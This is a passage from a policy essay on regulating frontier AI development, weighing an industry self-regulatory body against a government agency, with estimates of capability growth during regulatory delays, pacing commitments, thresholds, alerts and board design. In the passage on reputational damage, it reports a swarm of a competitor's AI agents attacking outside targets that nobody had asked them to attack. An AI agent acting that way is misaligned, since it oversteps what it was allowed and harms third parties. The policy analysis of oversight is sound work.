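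An industry body's likely advantage is therefore in getting and interpreting evidence, while an agency is better placed to make binding decisions. Congress has given at least one agency some of an SRO's advantages, such as industry funding and high salaries, although Thomas argues that it never does so, even if it could in theory. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks, stations examiners inside the largest of them and sets its own pay scales. But its pay is far below the $1 million a year that Thomas gives as a benchmark for a good AI engineer.

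An agency without the legal authority to act would have to wait for Congress to grant it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the problem to rousing Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to greet another tree.

### How much models improve during a delay

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that continues:

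growth during a delay = 2^(days / 110)

The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the last column starts from there.

| Delay | What has taken about this long | Growth | New time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | The SEC's first deadline for a FINRA rule | 1.3-fold | 36 hours |
| 91 days | Replies to NERC's data-center alert | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 240 days | The SEC's last deadline, or NERC's fast data-center project | 4.5-fold | 120 hours |
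| Two years | Drafting NERC's first winter standards | 100-fold | 2,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 120 hours is three weeks of work and 2,700 hours is more than a year. A safeguard designed for models that can work alone for a day might not suit models that can work alone for three weeks.

These figures measure how much capabilities grow during a delay, not whether that growth is accelerating. A constant doubling time means that capabilities keep growing at the same percentage rate. If AI speeds up research further, the doubling time will shorten, and capabilities will grow more during a delay than the table shows.

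The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change either way would still put the two-year figure between about 65-fold and 165-fold. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR has systematically misjudged how long people take.

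Equal multiples of an AI time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI, whose index Anthropic adapted, found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and models are therefore easier to train. A regulator that watched only these benchmarks could raise the alarm when research as a whole had hardly sped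 up.

However, waiting for better measures could be risky. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, a rule that took the full 240 days would arrive at about the time Claude took the lead.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Other brokers gain when FINRA expels a dishonest one, because customers trust the rest of the industry more and the expelled broker's customers need a new one. Thomas expects something similar among AI developers: since every rule burdens some of them more than others, at least one will always want it enforced. This is plausible for a rule about biological risk, which a developer with good safeguards could meet more easily than its rivals.

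An industry-wide slowdown is different because all the members may lose money. They would have to keep paying for computing power while they waited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

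The leader usually has the most to lose, depending on the kind of slowdown. If every developer stopped at once, the leader would keep its lead, but a limit on models that advance the frontier would restrain the leader first and let the others catch up. A company three months ahead could lose nearly its whole lead during a 90-day wait. If it expected AI to widen that lead every month, it would also give up the growth it expected.

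In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limiting the pace of progress would require other companies to join, and some of that coordination would need the government's help to be legal. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked for legislation that included a speed limit on AI improving itself.

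Anthropic has started with a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. At the current doubling time, horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46 to 76% in 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous capabilities were six generations of Claude away, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's six-week delay may matter more. Parekh describes it as a delay to pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, which would slow development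 and not just a release.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. This suggests investors didn't expect these steps to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. They might react very differently to a 90-day wait that rivals could ignore.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader might want rules that lock in its position. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favorably, which could mean that companies behind the leader want to restrain it. All three may also be sincere. Because the lead can change, a developer can't be sure whom a future limit will hurt. That should make a limit easier to agree on in advance than during an emergency, when everyone knows who is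 ahead.

### Disasters, liability and the threat of public rules

Nuclear utilities police each other partly because they share the bill for a large accident. AI developers have no similar arrangement, and Amodei would not create one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that courts should keep dividing responsibility by fault. This is fair to careful companies, but it gives them less reason to stop a careless rival. Mowshowitz agrees that existing liability should stay but argues that it can't create the right incentives on its own, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

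An example with invented numbers shows how far members' interests could differ from the public's. Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer $4 billion in profit, and a disaster would destroy the whole company, worth $1 trillion. The delay benefits the developer if it reduces the chance of a disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points (4 / 1,000). Now suppose the disaster would also cost everyone else $99 trillion. Counting that harm, the delay would be worth $4 billion if it reduced the chance by only 0.004 points (4 / 100,000). Customers would also lose something from the delay, so the public's figure should be somewhat higher. Even so, many risks would fall between the two figures, and members would accept them when the public would not.

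When one developer has an incident, the others share some of the damage to its reputation. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing role in building AI, and because a swarm of agents from OpenAI, a competitor, had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it, partly because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. An industry body would be easier to set up after such an incident, but gradual acceleration may never cause one.

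The threat of harsher public rules gives members another reason to act. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an SRO does just enough to keep the government out. The current threat is hard to judge because Congress has passed none of the several strict bills before it, and the June freeze was severe but unpredictable. Developers can prepare for a threat if they know what will trigger it, but otherwise they may put more effort into keeping officials friendly than into making research safer.

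### A small club with private evidence

Developers in an AI body with only a dozen members could easily watch each other, because their executives know one another and employees take some knowledge with them when they change companies. But the same closeness would make it easy for them to agree not to examine each other closely. A small body would also be less likely to include members whose business doesn't depend on frontier AI, comparable to the large electricity users who vote at NERC.

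Outsiders would struggle to notice if the body failed to act on alarming data, because they can't see inside AI companies as they could see Nasdaq's quotes. The law could require the body to publish how often members crossed a threshold and what it did each time, without naming the members. This would not reveal whether a decision was right, but it would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

### Access to internal data

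FINRA's audit trail and its power to demand records are the best precedents for giving a regulator continuous access. Amodei prefers to embed evaluators in each company, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. Their access would be more useful if the law guaranteed it.

Continuous access would also reveal acceleration that plans relying on pre-release testing can miss. A developer might use a model for research for four months before submitting it for release, and at the current rate, time horizons would more than double in that time. Even an earlier test of the model might not show how the company uses it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users, so the same model can do far more inside a lab.

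An industry body can have access to a company and still overlook problems. FINRA examined Madoff's firm regularly and missed the fraud, and people who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. A false alarm at this stage would do little harm, perhaps taking staff a few days to explain an odd result, unless the figures leaked and rivals sped up in response.

### Thresholds and alerts

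NERC's winter rules improved once they set a specific temperature for each power plant. A threshold fixed in advance could likewise save months of argument about whether AI research had sped up enough to matter. Members would also find it harder to change the threshold when they were about to cross it.

When a rule took effect would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose the threshold had been 2 when METR published its estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that applied when the central estimate reached 2 would not have taken effect in November, and neither would one that required 95% confidence that the threshold had been reached. A rule that applied as soon as evaluators could not rule out a factor of 2 would have taken effect. The body would also have to specify what to measure, because Cotra's arithmetic shows that a doubling of overall progress could correspond to a tenfold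 increase in researchers' work. Members could still exploit exceptions, as power-plant owners did, or avoid running benchmarks that might put them over the threshold.

Several thresholds would be better than one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. If that figure measured the same thing, a lower threshold of 1.5 could have triggered closer monitoring in September without stopping any research. A false alarm would then lead only to some extra reporting. If the only consequence were a 60-day halt, a false alarm would delay every developer by two months, and members would dispute even small differences in the estimates.

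An industry body could handle the lower levels with alerts like NERC's. NERC used its data-center alerts to gather evidence that helped produce a standard within eight months, while its voluntary guidance on cold weather produced no standard for years. An AI alert could require developers to report their latest measurements within a week and describe their current safeguards. The highest level would need a deadline for deciding on a binding rule.

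An alert fails if companies respond to it but carry on as before, or if it spurs rivals to go faster, so public alerts should describe only the industry as a whole. A single false alarm would only waste some time, but after repeated ones everyone would learn to ignore the next alert.

### The board and the agency

A public majority on the board is the usual protection against capture. The NASD adopted one after the Nasdaq scandal but still mishandled the warnings about Stanford, and FINRA now wants to give industry the larger share of seats. Nguyen and colleagues also describe "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. Barring members from working for a frontier developer for several years after they leave the board would help prevent this, though it would make recruiting harder.

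Public governors might accept too many false alarms because they would not personally lose money in a slowdown. Industry governors with too few votes to block a decision could still point out the costs and explain technical mistakes.

An AI body's staff should have to tell the agency when a developer crosses a threshold, without first asking the board or the members, so that the board can't withhold bad news. Peach Bottom is the strongest argument for this rule, since the NRC closed the plant only after engineers had complained directly to the commission.

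Developers might measure less or write less down. NERC keeps its information-sharing center separate from its enforcement staff for this reason, and the June freeze gave AI companies good reason to fear what officials might do with a warning. The law could reduce that fear by protecting companies from fines for honest reports, while still letting the agency require safeguards. A mistaken confidential notice would do little harm if officials only reviewed it, but could do a lot if they panicked.

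An agency that can act alone strengthens all the other remedies. The NRC's power to close a plant achieved what INPO's persuasion had not. Agency action would also avoid the problem in Alpine's case, because a public body would give the order. But for years FERC had the power to order winter standards and did not use it, so the agency should have to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on a serious warning. Because the president controls the agency, misuse of its power is also a real possibility.

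False alarms would do the most harm here, because an order like June's takes models away from customers overnight. An emergency order should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after 14 days, unless the agency renews it and gives reasons that a court can review. The order should cover the use of a model in research as well as its release.
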